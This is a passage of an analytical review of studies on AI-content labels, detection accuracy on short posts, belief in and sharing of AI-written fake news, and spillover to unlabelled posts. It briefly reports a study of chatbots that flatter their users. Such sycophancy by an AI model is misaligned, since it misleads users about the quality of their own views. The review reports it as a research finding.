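None of these tests measured accuracy specifically on posts of 20 to 50 words. Each word gives a detector a little evidence, so a short post provides much less than an article. A post such as "Elm Street bridge is closed from Monday" provides no evidence, because a person and a model could both write exactly those words.

Signal detection theory allows a rough estimate of the loss. If every word contributed the same amount of independent evidence, d' would grow with the square root of the number of words. Gemini 4 Carbon's results on documents averaging 751 words correspond to a d' of about 5.6. For a post of 50 words, that becomes

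d' = 5.6 × √(50 / 751) ≈ 1.5

and for 20 words it is about 0.9. An unbiased detector would then be right about 77% of the time on the longer post and 68% on the shorter one, which is still better than most readers. But a platform could not use it that way, because it would wrongly flag between a quarter and a third of human posts. If the platform allowed only 1% false alarms, the detector would catch about 19% of AI posts at 50 words and 8% at 20 words.

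These figures are probably too pessimistic. Much of the evidence in a long article is repetitive, so shortening the text should reduce detection less than the formula implies. A detector trained on short posts might also do better. But the estimate shows why we can't assume that a detector that catches 97% of AI-written articles would do as well on posts in a feed. If one post in ten were AI-written and the detector wrongly flagged 1% of human posts, between a third and a half of the flagged posts would be by people at these estimated detection rates, compared with about one in 12 at a 97% detection rate.

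A platform can also examine many posts from the same account together. Twenty 40-word posts contain as much text as a typical document in the November 2026 test, and a model's repeated phrases become easier to spot. This helps with automated accounts, but not with a person who occasionally asks a chatbot to write a post.

Platforms can therefore often identify AI writing in articles and long posts that their users would miss. With a single short post, a platform may have to leave most AI writing unlabelled to avoid falsely accusing many people of using AI.

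## Whether AI-written falsehoods are believed and shared more

An origin label can reduce the harm from fake news only if the harm depends on the origin. AI-written falsehoods might do more harm because they are more convincing than human ones, because readers share them more often, or because there are many more of them. The Zurich readers rejected human falsehoods only slightly more often than GPT-3's (92% against 89%). Later experiments used newer models and asked about sharing as well as belief.

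### War news in 27 countries

Stefkovics and Gere (2026), in *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, surveyed 27,227 people in 27 European countries in May and June 2025, about 1,000 in each. They collected real stories about the Russo-Ukrainian war from established news outlets, along with false ones that were known misinformation or built on recurring false narratives. They then gave GPT-4o each headline and asked it for a short news item with a similar title, some extra detail and a picture.

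Each respondent saw eight items, two of each kind, and never both versions of the same story. None of them knew which items came from a model. Respondents rated how real each item seemed, from 1 to 4, and how likely they were to share it on social media. The table gives the average truth ratings, with the countries that border Russia or Ukraine shown separately.

| Items | Bordering countries | Other countries |
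|---|---|---|
| Real, by people | 2.54 | 2.57 |
| Real, by GPT-4o | 2.63 | 2.64 |
| False, by people | 2.08 | 2.14 |
| False, by GPT-4o | 2.13 | 2.19 |

Whether a story was true mattered far more than whether a human or GPT-4o wrote it. For belief, human-written false items scored half a standard deviation below human-written real ones, while GPT-4o's false items scored only 0.07 standard deviations above the human-written false ones. For willingness to share, the difference between the two sets of false items was only 0.02. With real and false items combined, 31% of answers about GPT-4o's items and 29% of answers about human-written ones favoured sharing. Stefkovics and Gere had predicted that people would believe and share AI-generated news less. They describe the evidence for this as weak, but the small differences they found were in the opposite direction.

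The results varied little by country. In every country, respondents tended to rate real news above false news, and the difference between human and AI items was minimal. The gap between real and false news followed no clear regional pattern, whereas an earlier study had found that Northern and Western Europeans believed falsehoods about the war less than Southern and Eastern Europeans did. Stefkovics and Gere suggest that they found no such pattern because their items lacked the cues, such as a familiar outlet or a political slant, that make countries differ in real life. Women, younger people, people with less education and people who scored lower on a test of reflective thinking were worse at telling real items from false ones, but no group responded very differently to the human and AI versions.

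Stefkovics and Gere found that respondents rated human- and AI-generated news similarly, and concluded that people do not differentiate between the two. But they did not ask respondents to identify the source, so someone who recognised every AI-made picture and didn't care would have given the same ratings as someone who recognised none.

The war stories were much harder to judge than the Zurich tweets. Respondents rated 34% of the false items and 57% of the real ones "mostly" or "completely" real. Treating "false" as the target gives a hit rate of 0.66 and a false-alarm rate of 0.43, so d' is about 0.59, compared with about 2 in Zurich. If AI authorship made falsehoods much more convincing, the effect could easily have appeared in these ratings.

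However, people had supplied all the false claims, and GPT-4o only reworded and illustrated them. Local experts then translated the English texts, so in most countries respondents read both versions in a translator's words. The experiment therefore shows that an existing falsehood gains little credibility when a model rewords and illustrates it. It did not test how people respond to falsehoods that a model invents.

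Even the small advantage for GPT-4o is uncertain. The paper gives the total as 24 items, although eight real and eight false stories in two versions each would make 32. Either way, there were only six or eight items of each kind, so a single striking picture could have shifted the average. The reported standard error of 0.01 does not allow for this, because the statistical model accounts for differences between respondents and countries but not between stories.

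### Claims that had already spread

Readers believed falsehoods less when a model had to come up with them itself. In *Comparing the willingness to share for human-generated vs. AI-generated fake news*, Bashardoust, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2024) showed 988 Americans 20 false claims about COVID-19, ten by people and ten by GPT-4, without telling them that any were false. On average, readers rated 49.6% of the human claims as accurate, compared with 36.3% of GPT-4's. They were about equally willing to share both kinds, at 11.6% for the human claims and 11.9% for GPT-4's.

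The experiment compared GPT-4's first drafts with human claims that had probably already spread more than most invented stories do. GPT-4's claims came from a one-line prompt that didn't ask for anything convincing: "Write an incorrect statement about COVID-19 and put it in quotation marks." The human claims came from earlier research on misinformation and from the fact-checking sites Snopes and PolitiFact. Fact-checkers tend to examine claims that are already circulating.

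The human and GPT-4 claims also differed in kind. One of the human claims was that the Federal Emergency Management Agency had proposed martial law, a specific event that few readers could check from memory. One of GPT-4's was that the virus spreads only in cold weather or dry places, which anyone who remembered a summer outbreak could reject. Bashardoust and colleagues suggest that their result also differs from the one in Zurich because people's tweets contain grammatical errors that may make them look false, while news items seldom contain such errors. That may contribute, but the way they selected the claims could explain the difference on its own.

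Belief in a claim and willingness to share it were only weakly related, with a correlation of 0.16. Given that correlation, the 13-point gap in belief would predict that GPT-4's claims were shared only about 1.4 points less than human-written ones, but they were shared 0.3 points more, with a margin of error of about one point. So GPT-4's claims were shared slightly more than their credibility would predict, but not by enough to suggest that people have some special reason to share AI-written falsehoods.

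Both experiments measured only what people said they would share. Bashardoust and colleagues' respondents were also unusually careful, since only 1,185 of the 3,610 people recruited passed the attention checks and finished the survey. People scrolling through a feed pay less attention, and some share things without considering whether they are true.

Together, the experiments suggest that the claim itself matters more than whether a person or an AI words it. A fairer test of claims invented by a model would allow for unsuccessful ones, since many of the false claims people invent never spread. Researchers could have a model write several hundred false claims, keep the few that test readers most want to share, and compare those with human claims that have spread. The 36.3% figure probably understates what a determined user of GPT-4 could have achieved by selecting claims this way.

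### Flagged images and videos on X

Data from X show how people respond to real posts, but the AI-made content in them is mainly pictures and videos rather than text. Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, collected about 152,000 posts that users had called misleading in Community Notes up to January 2026. They used keywords and a language model to sort the posts into AI-generated, edited and miscaptioned, where miscaptioned means a genuine image or video with a false description.

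| | Share of image posts | Over-representation among viral images | Share of video posts | Over-representation among viral videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscaptioned | 60.2% | 0.91 | 75.6% | 0.97 |
| Edited | 23.3% | 1.02 | 9.3% | 1.13 |
| AI-generated | 16.3% | 1.56 | 12.8% | 1.25 |

Chrysidis and colleagues counted a post as viral if its likes, reposts and replies put it in the top 1% for its month. AI images were 56% more common among viral posts than among all image posts in the collection (a ratio of 1.56). By these figures, AI images still made up only about a quarter of the viral image posts, while miscaptioned images made up more than half. Origin labels would therefore have missed most of the misleading pictures that spread furthest.

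The extra reach of AI images may also partly reflect how the posts were collected. Someone has to see a post and doubt it before it gets a note. The median time to a first note was 11.7 hours for posts with AI images and 9.4 hours for posts with miscaptioned ones. If an AI image has to reach more people before anyone questions it, the AI images in the collection will be unusually popular, even if AI images in general spread no further than others.

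AI-generated posts attracted likes more than replies or reposts. The same pattern appears in an earlier collection of misleading posts from X, the one where AI-generated posts were more cheerful than the rest. In that collection, posts with AI-made media received 34% more likes but only 11% more reposts than other misleading posts, after adjusting for differences such as the number of followers. They were no more believable overall. A language model rated 45% of them as highly believable, against 42% of the others, but it also put slightly more of them in the lowest category. Many were entertaining, and people can like a funny AI picture of the pope without believing it is real.

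Unlike a written claim, a picture or video can serve as evidence of the event it shows, so its origin can bear directly on whether a post is true. If a model made footage of an explosion, for example, the footage is not evidence that the explosion happened. This may be one reason why Community Notes raters agreed on a verdict for at least one note on 36% of posts with AI-generated videos, compared with 30% of posts with miscaptioned videos.

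The case for origin labels is therefore stronger for realistic images than for text, but AI images are getting harder to detect automatically. Chrysidis and colleagues tested six programs on images from these posts, and all six caught a smaller share of the AI images from late 2025 than of those from early 2023. Google's Gemma 3 caught 82% of the earlier images and 62% of the later ones.

### Cheap production and limited demand

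Even if AI-written falsehoods are no more convincing than human ones, there could be far more of them. McKay, Tenove and colleagues argue in *Harmful Hallucinations* that generative AI lowers the cost of disinformation tactics already common on social media. Bashardoust and colleagues point out that a model can produce dozens of versions of the same story within seconds, faster than fact-checkers can respond. On this view, the main danger is volume, which experiments comparing one AI item with one human item don't measure.

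Some evidence suggests that people who use AI publish more. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, used a detector to estimate how much AI went into nearly a million LinkedIn posts. People whose use of AI increased posted 10.7% more often in the second half of the study period than in the first, while those whose use barely changed posted 5.7% less often. But people whose use of AI decreased also posted 4.5% more often, so AI may not be the main cause. A person's more AI-assisted posts also received slightly more reactions and comments, mostly because they were longer and contained fewer links. These posts were not fake news, but the study shows that heavy use of AI does not necessarily drive readers away.

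Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, reply that producing more falsehoods does not mean people will see or believe more of them. They break the argument from volume into three assumptions: that AI will increase misinformation more than reliable information, that people will see the extra misinformation, and that it will persuade them. They accept the first for the sake of argument and focus on the other two.

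Reach is the main obstacle, in their view, because attention is limited and false posts compete with everything else in a feed. But limited attention alone doesn't prevent people from seeing more fake news. Suppose that one post in 100 is false and that people read posts at random. If the number of false posts grows tenfold and the number of true posts stays the same, 10 of every 109 posts will be false, or about 9%. People who read the same number of posts as before would then see about nine times as much fake news.

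The argument assumes that people don't read at random, and Simon and Altay have evidence for this. Most people get their news from a few sources they trust. Research finds that exposure to misinformation is low overall and concentrated in a small group who actively look for it. Those people already have more false stories than they can read, and the stories don't need to be sophisticated, since an old photograph with a new caption is enough. The data from X support this last point, as miscaptioned images and videos remained the largest category even after AI tools became widely available.

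In one field experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters each saw an average of 754 political advertisements over eight months, with minimal effect. The experiment is a useful test of volume because it measured the effect of hundreds of messages rather than one. It is weaker evidence about false reports of events, because advertisements try to change voters' preferences, which are hard to shift. A false report about when a polling station closes only has to be believed for a day.

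The argument from demand is also weakest for that kind of falsehood. People don't seek out the wrong date of a local vote, and there may be no trusted source in the same feed to contradict it. *Don't Panic (Yet)* concedes that AI-generated content could have more influence where little other information is available. Writing a separate false report for each of 500 towns used to take a lot of work and now takes very little. Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* similarly finds that generative AI had changed the information landscape less than people expected, but that even a small amount of AI content could do harm, for instance in a last-minute attempt to deter people from voting.

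Counting AI posts cannot show whether people see more fake news overall. On X, the number of notes about AI-generated videos jumped after the release of the video models Sora 2 and Veo 3.1, which shows that cheaper tools lead to more AI content. But Simon and Altay could still be right that people see no more fake news than before, if AI videos are replacing miscaptioned ones. Researchers would need viewing data, which the platforms hold, to measure what share of the posts people view are false and whether that share rises when new tools appear.

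If the problem turns out to be the volume of false posts, labels would not reduce it directly, because posts labelled as AI-generated stay in the feed. Labels would help only if readers then skipped those posts or believed them less, or if the platform showed them to fewer people, which it could do without displaying a label.

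## Experiments that put labels on AI-made content

To test whether readers respond to labels, researchers show some people a post with a label and others the same post without one. Some experiments measure how accurate people think the post is, while others measure whether it changes their opinion or whether they would share it. A label can affect one of these without affecting the others.

### "Generated using AI" against "could mislead people"

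*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared origin labels with warning labels on pictures in two experiments, one with 3,223 Americans in October 2023 and another with 4,356 in December. Each person saw one social media post containing an AI-generated picture that journalists or fact-checkers had already identified as misleading. The first experiment used 14 such posts and the second used 29. Some people saw the post unaltered, and others saw it with a small banner under the picture.

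Participants first said how likely they were to share the post, like it, comment on it or look for more information. After an unrelated task that took their minds off the label, they rated how strongly they believed the post's main claim. The table shows how much some of the labels lowered belief, in standard deviations.

| What the label said | Experiment | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| "generated using artificial intelligence" | First | −0.14 |
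| "altered, manipulated, or fabricated" | First | −0.27 |
| "False", with a mention of fact-checkers | First | −0.23 |
| "generated using artificial intelligence" | Second | about −0.23 |
| "edited or digitally altered" | Second | about −0.17 |
| "could mislead people" | Second | about −0.21 |
| Generated using AI and could mislead | Second | −0.34 |
| Edited or altered and could mislead | Second | −0.28 |

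Wittenberg and colleagues report average effects on belief of −0.14, which would move someone from the middle of the unlabelled group to about its 44th percentile, and −0.34, which would move them to about the 37th.

Every label lowered belief, and in the second experiment the plain AI label lowered it about as much as the warning. Participants rated the AI label more helpful than "could mislead people" for working out whether the post was true. That reaction is sensible for a picture, because an AI-generated picture is not evidence that an event happened, but it would be less sensible for text.

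The AI label did little to discourage sharing, with effects of −0.04 and −0.07, neither distinguishable from zero. In the first experiment, the other three labels reduced willingness to share by an average of about 0.19. Wittenberg and colleagues conclude that warnings, or labels that combine a warning with the origin, are better suited to misinformation. The second experiment supports this less strongly. The three labels that included "could mislead people" lowered willingness to share by only about 0.13 on average, and many of the engagement results were no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of tests.

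All these effects may be smaller on a real platform. Some participants said they had not noticed the banner at first, even though they saw only one post.

### The discount on true headlines

Every post in those experiments was misleading, so any loss of belief was an improvement. Researchers have to label true items as well to see how origin labels affect accurate content.

Before ChatGPT existed, Longoni, Fradkin and colleagues showed 4,034 Americans real headlines about COVID-19, half true and half false, each labeled as written by a human reporter or an AI reporter (*News from Generative Artificial Intelligence Is Believed Less*, 2022). In the larger experiment, each person saw only one kind of label. The AI label lowered accuracy ratings by 0.068 points for true headlines and 0.085 for false ones, on a scale from 1 to 4. In the other experiment, people saw both kinds of label, which made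 the contrast more obvious, and ratings fell by 0.140 and 0.143. The paper describes the larger experiment's average drop of 0.076 points as 7.6 percentage points, which overstates it, because 0.076 is about 2.5% of the scale's range.

Altay and Gilardi tested 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In their first experiment, they had ChatGPT write new versions of true and false headlines and tested the label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" on both the human and AI versions. The label lowered ratings of AI-written headlines, averaged across accuracy and willingness to share, by 0.17 points on a six-point scale. Labeling headlines as false lowered ratings by 0.56 points. Human-written headlines wrongly labeled as AI-generated lost between 0.12 and 0.20 points, depending on the comparison.

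Without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's versions 0.23 points more accurate than the human ones. The label lowered their accuracy ratings by 0.21 points, almost cancelling that advantage.

A label that lowers belief in true and false items equally does not help readers tell them apart. Whether it does more good than harm depends on which posts carry it. If nine in ten labelled posts are accurate, the label will make readers slightly more doubtful of nine accurate posts for every false one. "False" labels avoid this problem if the fact-checkers are right, because they appear only on false posts.

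Altay and Gilardi's second experiment helps explain the discount. The label had no detectable effect when they told readers that a journalist had written the article and AI had only improved its clarity and style, or that AI had written a first draft from a journalist's sources. The discount appeared when they said that AI had chosen the topic and written everything, and it was about the same when they gave no explanation. Readers who see "AI-generated" apparently assume that no person was involved.

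Most of these studies rely on self-selected volunteers, but the discount also appears in a random sample of the public. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) surveyed 3,861 British adults, chosen at random from postal addresses, in mid-2024. Participants read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, on a page made to look like BBC News. For half of them, the article ended with "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence" and a small "AI" icon. The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and interest in learning more by 0.096 points on a four-point scale. It did not change concern about misinformation in online news.

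Wang and colleagues had first given half the sample a short description of generative AI and its use in news. The label lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.08 points among people who had read the description and about 0.24 among those who had not, although the researchers had expected the description to make the label more damaging. If unfamiliarity with AI causes part of this drop, the drop may shrink as people get used to AI. At the time of the survey, only 7% of the British public used ChatGPT every week.

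### Labels on messages that change opinions

People may also change their minds because of a text they don't fully trust. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a label stating the text's origin prevents this. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans read a message of about 100 words written by GPT-4o on one of four policy questions, such as whether colleges should pay athletes salaries. They rated their agreement with its position from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

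The researchers told one group that the message came from "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", told another that it came from a human policy expert with the same training, and gave a third group no source. Agreement rose by 9.74 points on average.

| Stated source | Average rise in agreement |
|---|---|
| Expert AI model | 9.44 |
| Human policy expert | 10.73 |
| None | 9.35 |

The fairest test of a labelling policy compares the AI label with no label, because human posts would normally carry no label. After adjusting for the topic and participants' earlier views, the message's effect was 0.11 points larger with the AI label than with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). The label might therefore have removed up to about a fifth of the message's effect, but probably not more. It also made no significant difference to accuracy ratings or willingness to share.

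Gallegos and colleagues report that 94.6% of people in the AI group believed the label. That figure is probably too high, because under the criteria in their 2025 preprint it also includes people who hadn't questioned who wrote the message until the researchers asked. Still, the label was hard to miss, because participants had to choose one of ten numbered "expert AI models" before reading.

The result may not apply to ordinary labels on fake news. The word "expert" could have offset any distrust of AI. The researchers had also corrected GPT-4o's factual errors, and each message cited evidence from bodies such as the Food and Drug Administration. Readers could trust those sources without trusting the model, whereas an invented news report may give them nothing to rely on except the writer's word.

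The British survey also found no significant effect on opinion. Support for universal basic income was 0.022 points lower with the label, on a five-point scale. This is weaker evidence than the American result, because Wang and colleagues did not measure support beforehand or include a group that read no article, so they could not tell whether the article persuaded anyone. If it didn't, the label had no persuasive effect to reduce.

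### Warning about the source or correcting the claim

In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with deliberately misleading text and a total of 1,223 Americans. In the second, 620 people read either a short neutral introduction to economics or the same introduction followed by seven misleading arguments for trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. The arguments came from ChatGPT and included invented experts and statistics. Participants then rated statements about the topic to measure how much the article had influenced their reasoning.

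The article influenced people whether its byline named ChatGPT or "Alex Kennedy", with no significant difference between the two. Some of those who saw the ChatGPT byline also received a warning, a correction or both. The 301-word warning, shown before the article, stated that AI systems can be biased and invent evidence. The 77-word correction, shown afterwards, summarised the case against the theory and stated that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading.

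The warning made people trust AI less in general, but it did not reduce the article's influence by a statistically significant amount (d = 0.25). The correction reduced that influence significantly (d = 0.36). When people received both, their answers were no longer distinguishable from those of people who had read only the neutral introduction. The combined reduction was about d = 0.65, roughly the sum of the two separate effects.

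The difference between corrections and source warnings was not significant, and with only about 100 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. It therefore doesn't establish that corrections work and source warnings don't. The combined result suggests that the warning did help, but the warning was far longer than any label a platform would use. In the first experiment, the short notice that ChatGPT shows its users ("ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info.") had no detectable effect on trust or reasoning.

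*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment with chatbots that flatter their users. Telling people about the flattery lowered their trust in the chatbot but had little effect on how much they followed its advice. A plain notice that they were dealing with an AI changed neither.

### Why the results seem to conflict

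Some of these studies found that AI labels reduce credibility, while others found almost no effect. The results differ partly because the studies measured different things on different scales. The table converts each result to a percentage of its scale's range. An asterisk marks results that are not distinguishable from zero.

| Experiment | Perceived accuracy | Willingness to share | Agreement with a policy |
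|---|---|---|---|
| Longoni and colleagues, one kind of tag | −2.5% | | |
| Longoni and colleagues, both kinds of tag | −4.8% | | |
| Altay and Gilardi, first experiment | −4.2% | −2.4%* | |
| Altay and Gilardi, second experiment | −2.4% | −2.0%* | |
| Wang and colleagues | −4.1% | | −0.6%* |
| Gallegos and colleagues | −0.4%* | −1.7%* | +0.1%* |

A small loss of perceived accuracy should have only a tiny effect on persuasion. In the American policy experiment, the unlabelled messages averaged about 64 out of 100 for accuracy, so a label that took off four points would have lowered the rating by about 6%. If persuasion fell by the same proportion, the average change of opinion would have dropped by about 0.6 points, which is too little for the experiment to detect.

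How persuasive people say a message is can also differ from whether it persuades them. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by AI rather than by a human. Those judgments may reflect people's opinion of AI rather than the arguments' effect on their views.

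But measuring different outcomes cannot fully explain the studies' different results, because Gallegos and colleagues also measured accuracy and found almost no change. Their figures allow for a loss of at most about 2.7 points, less than the four points that the article about basic income lost among British readers. The most obvious explanation is the "expert" wording, and the quality of the evidence in the messages could be another.

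The estimated effects of labels on sharing are all negative but imprecise. In Altay and Gilardi's first experiment, willingness to share was already low, averaging 2.29 on the six-point scale, so a label had little room to reduce it. A small effect could therefore go undetected in surveys.

TikTok data suggest that labels can reduce engagement. In *Made with AI* (2024), Carney, Riveros and Tully compared responses to posts before and after the platform required creators to disclose AI-generated content. They analysed over 1.1 million posts from 8,650 accounts, according to *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*, a summary in the Science Says newsletter. They also ran eight experiments and concluded that disclosure reduces engagement by making viewers feel less connected to the creator, partly because viewers think the creator made less effort. The researchers found no sign that viewers doubted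 the quality of the content.

That finding is compatible with Wittenberg and colleagues' result for misleading pictures. A label can weaken followers' relationship with a TikTok creator, but people have no such relationship with a stranger who posts a fake picture of an arrest. The drop in engagement on TikTok is therefore poor evidence that labels would slow the spread of fake news.

### A right to know

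Origin labels may be justified even if they don't change beliefs, because people may have a right to know whether a person or a machine wrote what they are reading. Their reasons for wanting to know can be unrelated to whether the text is true. Someone might not want to argue with a program. A council that receives 200 posts objecting to its bridge repairs needs to know whether 200 residents wrote them, even if the posts are accurate. And a moving account of a night in hospital means something different to readers if it didn't come from anyone's experience.

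Readers cannot tell from the text alone whether an AI wrote it. GPT-4o wrote every message in an experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, but only 31% of the people who received no label thought the author was an AI. Another 39% thought it was a person, and the rest weren't sure. Labels can provide this information. Wittenberg and colleagues found that labeling a picture as AI-made improved people's understanding of how it was made by 0.65 standard deviations more than a label saying it "could mislead people".

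People also say they want labels. Most participants in Altay and Gilardi's first experiment favoured labelling AI-generated content, although about 60% expected the labels to make them less likely to believe headlines and less willing to share them. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) cites research in which users said they would prefer labels on all AI-generated content on social media. Users may feel deceived if they find out only later that AI made something, according to Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement*.

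If a label is meant to inform, its failure to change opinions is not an objection to it. Wang and colleagues interpret their results partly this way, since the label told readers about the source without reducing support for the policy. The main drawback is then that labels make readers trust accurate content less. The effect is small for any one post, but it harms people who have done nothing wrong, including those whose own writing a platform mislabels as AI-made.

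*Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reports that, across 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, people who disclosed using AI were trusted less, whether disclosure was voluntary or required. This gives honest users a reason not to disclose it. Labels on some posts may also make unlabelled ones seem slightly more authentic, as Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) found for images in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*.

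A right to know also requires that the label be accurate about what AI did. Most readers would take "AI-generated" to mean that a chatbot wrote the whole post, so the label would mislead them if a person wrote the post and a chatbot tidied it up. "AI edited the wording" would be more informative, and judging by Altay and Gilardi's second experiment, it would probably reduce the author's credibility only slightly or not at all. But a platform often can't tell from the finished text how much the author contributed, so it would usually have to rely on the author to say.

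## What partial labelling does to posts without a label

No platform labels every AI-made post, but readers who have seen labels on some posts may assume that a person made any post without one. That assumption is often reasonable. The harm comes if they then assume the post is true, because people write fake news too. If someone's cousin writes a false rumour about a bridge, for example, the post would correctly have no AI label.

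### Warnings and the implied truth effect

The implied truth effect is the extra credibility that headlines without warnings gain when other headlines carry them. Researchers first found it with fact-checkers' warnings. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 5,271 Americans 24 headlines, half of them false. For some participants, six of the 12 false headlines carried the notice "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook had introduced after the 2016 election. The notice lowered the perceived accuracy of those headlines from 0.220 to 0.187 on a scale from 0 to 1. But ratings rose from 0.220 to 0.229 for false headlines without the notice, and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones.

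The second experiment used a more noticeable warning, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture, on 12 of 16 false headlines. A third group also saw "TRUE" stamped on 12 of 16 true headlines. The table shows how often the 1,568 participants said they would consider sharing a headline.

| Headlines | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, with a stamp | | 16.1% | 13.7% |
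| False, without a stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, with a stamp | | | 46.0% |
| True, without a stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that the readers' inference is "actually perfectly rational", and the arithmetic supports him. If a share t of headlines is true and fact-checkers catch a share q of the false ones without making mistakes, then

chance that a headline without a warning is true = t / (t + (1 − t)(1 − q))

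With t = 0.5 and q = 0.75, as in this experiment, the chance that an unstamped headline is true is 0.5 / 0.625, or 80%, so a missing "FALSE" stamp was good evidence of truth. When 12 true headlines also had stamps, four true and four false headlines remained unstamped. The chance fell back to 50%, and the implied truth effect disappeared.

### A feed of 1,000 posts

Origin labels support the same inference much less, because platforms attach them according to how a post was made. Suppose a feed has 200 AI-made posts, 20% of them false, and 800 human-made posts, 10% of them false. The platform labels 60% of the AI-made posts and mistakenly labels 2% of the human-made ones, regardless of whether the posts are true.

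| | Posts | Made by AI | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a label | 136 | 120 (88%) | about 26 (19%) |
| Without a label | 864 | 80 (9%) | about 94 (11%) |
| Whole feed | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 120 (12%) |

About 9% of posts without a label are made by AI, compared with 20% of all posts. The share that is false barely differs, at 11% of posts without a label and 12% of all posts. About 94 of the 120 false posts have no label, and people wrote 78 of those.

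Better labelling would barely help. Even if the platform labelled every AI post and no human ones, 80 of the 120 false posts would still be unlabelled, and 10% of unlabelled posts would be false. If AI posts were false no more often than human ones, readers could learn nothing from a missing label about whether a post was true.

A reader who believed every unlabelled post and rejected every labelled one would reject 21% of the false posts and 13% of the true ones. That corresponds to a d' of about 0.35, lower than the 0.59 Europeans achieved on war news without labels.

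### Real pictures with false stories

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested whether readers use labels this way. In April 2025, they asked 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union whether the claim in each of 24 posts was true. Each post had a picture and a short caption, and most came from fact-checking sites.

One group saw no labels. A second saw "AI-Generated" on all 12 AI-made pictures and on nothing else. For the last group, one in three posts was mislabelled, so some AI-made pictures had no label and some human-made ones had one. The table compares the first group with the other two combined. The changes are calculated from the odds ratios in the researchers' statistical model, for a typical participant and post.

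| Picture | Claim | Example | Change in belief with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made | False | A migrant mob stormed a hospital in Birmingham | −3 points |
| AI-made | True | Lady Gaga will appear in the second season of *Wednesday* | −5 points |
| Human-made | False | A new animal species is taking over at Chernobyl | +3 points |
| Human-made | True | An officer saved ballots from arson in Vancouver, Washington | No clear change |

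Participants rejected 84.9% of the false claims with AI pictures when the pictures were labelled, compared with 82.1% when they were not. But the labels also made them more sceptical of true claims with AI pictures and more receptive to false claims with human-made ones. Overall, participants became slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones (d' fell from 0.47 to 0.41). That fall is only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), so it is safer to conclude that the labels moved mistakes from one kind of post to another without reducing them.

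Belief in false claims with human-made pictures did not differ significantly between the group with perfect labels and the group with faulty ones. This fits the 1,000-post example, in which human falsehoods stay unlabelled even when labelling is more complete.

The readers' reasoning is partly sound for pictures. If a missing label means that a photograph is real, the photograph is evidence of some event, but it may not be the event the post describes. One post in the experiment used a photograph of a 2014 fire to claim that Sean Combs's mansion had burned down. Such miscaptioned pictures are the largest group of misleading image posts in Chrysidis and colleagues' data from X, so even a small rise in belief could affect many posts.

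Höltervennhoff and colleagues offer two explanations. Readers may assume that the platform labels everything false, or the labels may draw their attention to AI and away from older kinds of deception. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It used only six posts of each kind. Its statistical model allowed for some claims being harder to judge than others, but not for labels affecting some posts more than others, so one or two unusual posts could account for much of the three-point rise. The researchers also had to make the posts that paired true claims with AI pictures themselves, by rewriting the captions of false posts.

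### How large the spillover is

Pawelczyk and colleagues labelled only half of the AI pictures, which is closer to the conditions of a real feed. They showed 877 German Instagram users six AI-made or AI-altered pictures and six authentic news photographs, and asked whether the event in each had happened. Two groups saw three of the six AI pictures with a label that read either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Belief in the unlabelled pictures rose by 0.019 points on a scale from 0 to 1, about a fifth as much as belief in the labelled ones fell.

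Most of that gain may have been harmless. Belief in the authentic photographs rose by 0.024 points, while belief in the unlabelled AI pictures rose by 0.011, which is not distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two increases was not significant either. Because the authentic photographs all showed real events, believing them more was an improvement. The experiment did not include real photographs with false captions, the kind of post where Höltervennhoff and colleagues found harm.

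*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports a similar spillover from two much larger experiments, with 11,044 participants in total. Partial labelling made unlabelled content in political news posts seem more authentic. This supports the idea that readers take a missing label as a sign that a human made the content, but a reader can accept that a picture is authentic and still doubt the claim beside it.

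The evidence for text is weaker. Altay and Gilardi found no spillover from labelled headlines to unlabelled ones. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that misinformation in text and pictures may affect people differently. One plausible reason is that a human-made photograph can be evidence of an event, while a headline is little more credible because a person wrote it. Altay and Gilardi's participants also did not take "AI-generated" to mean "false", so they had less reason to take a missing label to mean "true".

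Where a spillover exists, the overall effect of labelling depends on the share of false posts that have labels. If a label lowers belief in a false post by w and the spillover raises belief in each unlabelled one by s, average belief in false posts falls only if more than s / (s + w) of them have labels. Pennycook and colleagues put this threshold at about a third for warnings. Their figures for false headlines give 32% for sharing and 21% for belief. The German results give 17%.

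In the 1,000-post example, labels cover 21% of the false posts. With the German effect sizes, average belief in false posts would fall by about 0.005 on the 0-to-1 scale. If the spillover to unlabelled posts were a third of the direct effect instead of a fifth, average belief would rise by about the same amount. Both changes are tiny, and the experiments are not precise enough to show whether belief would rise or fall.

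### Explaining what the labels mean

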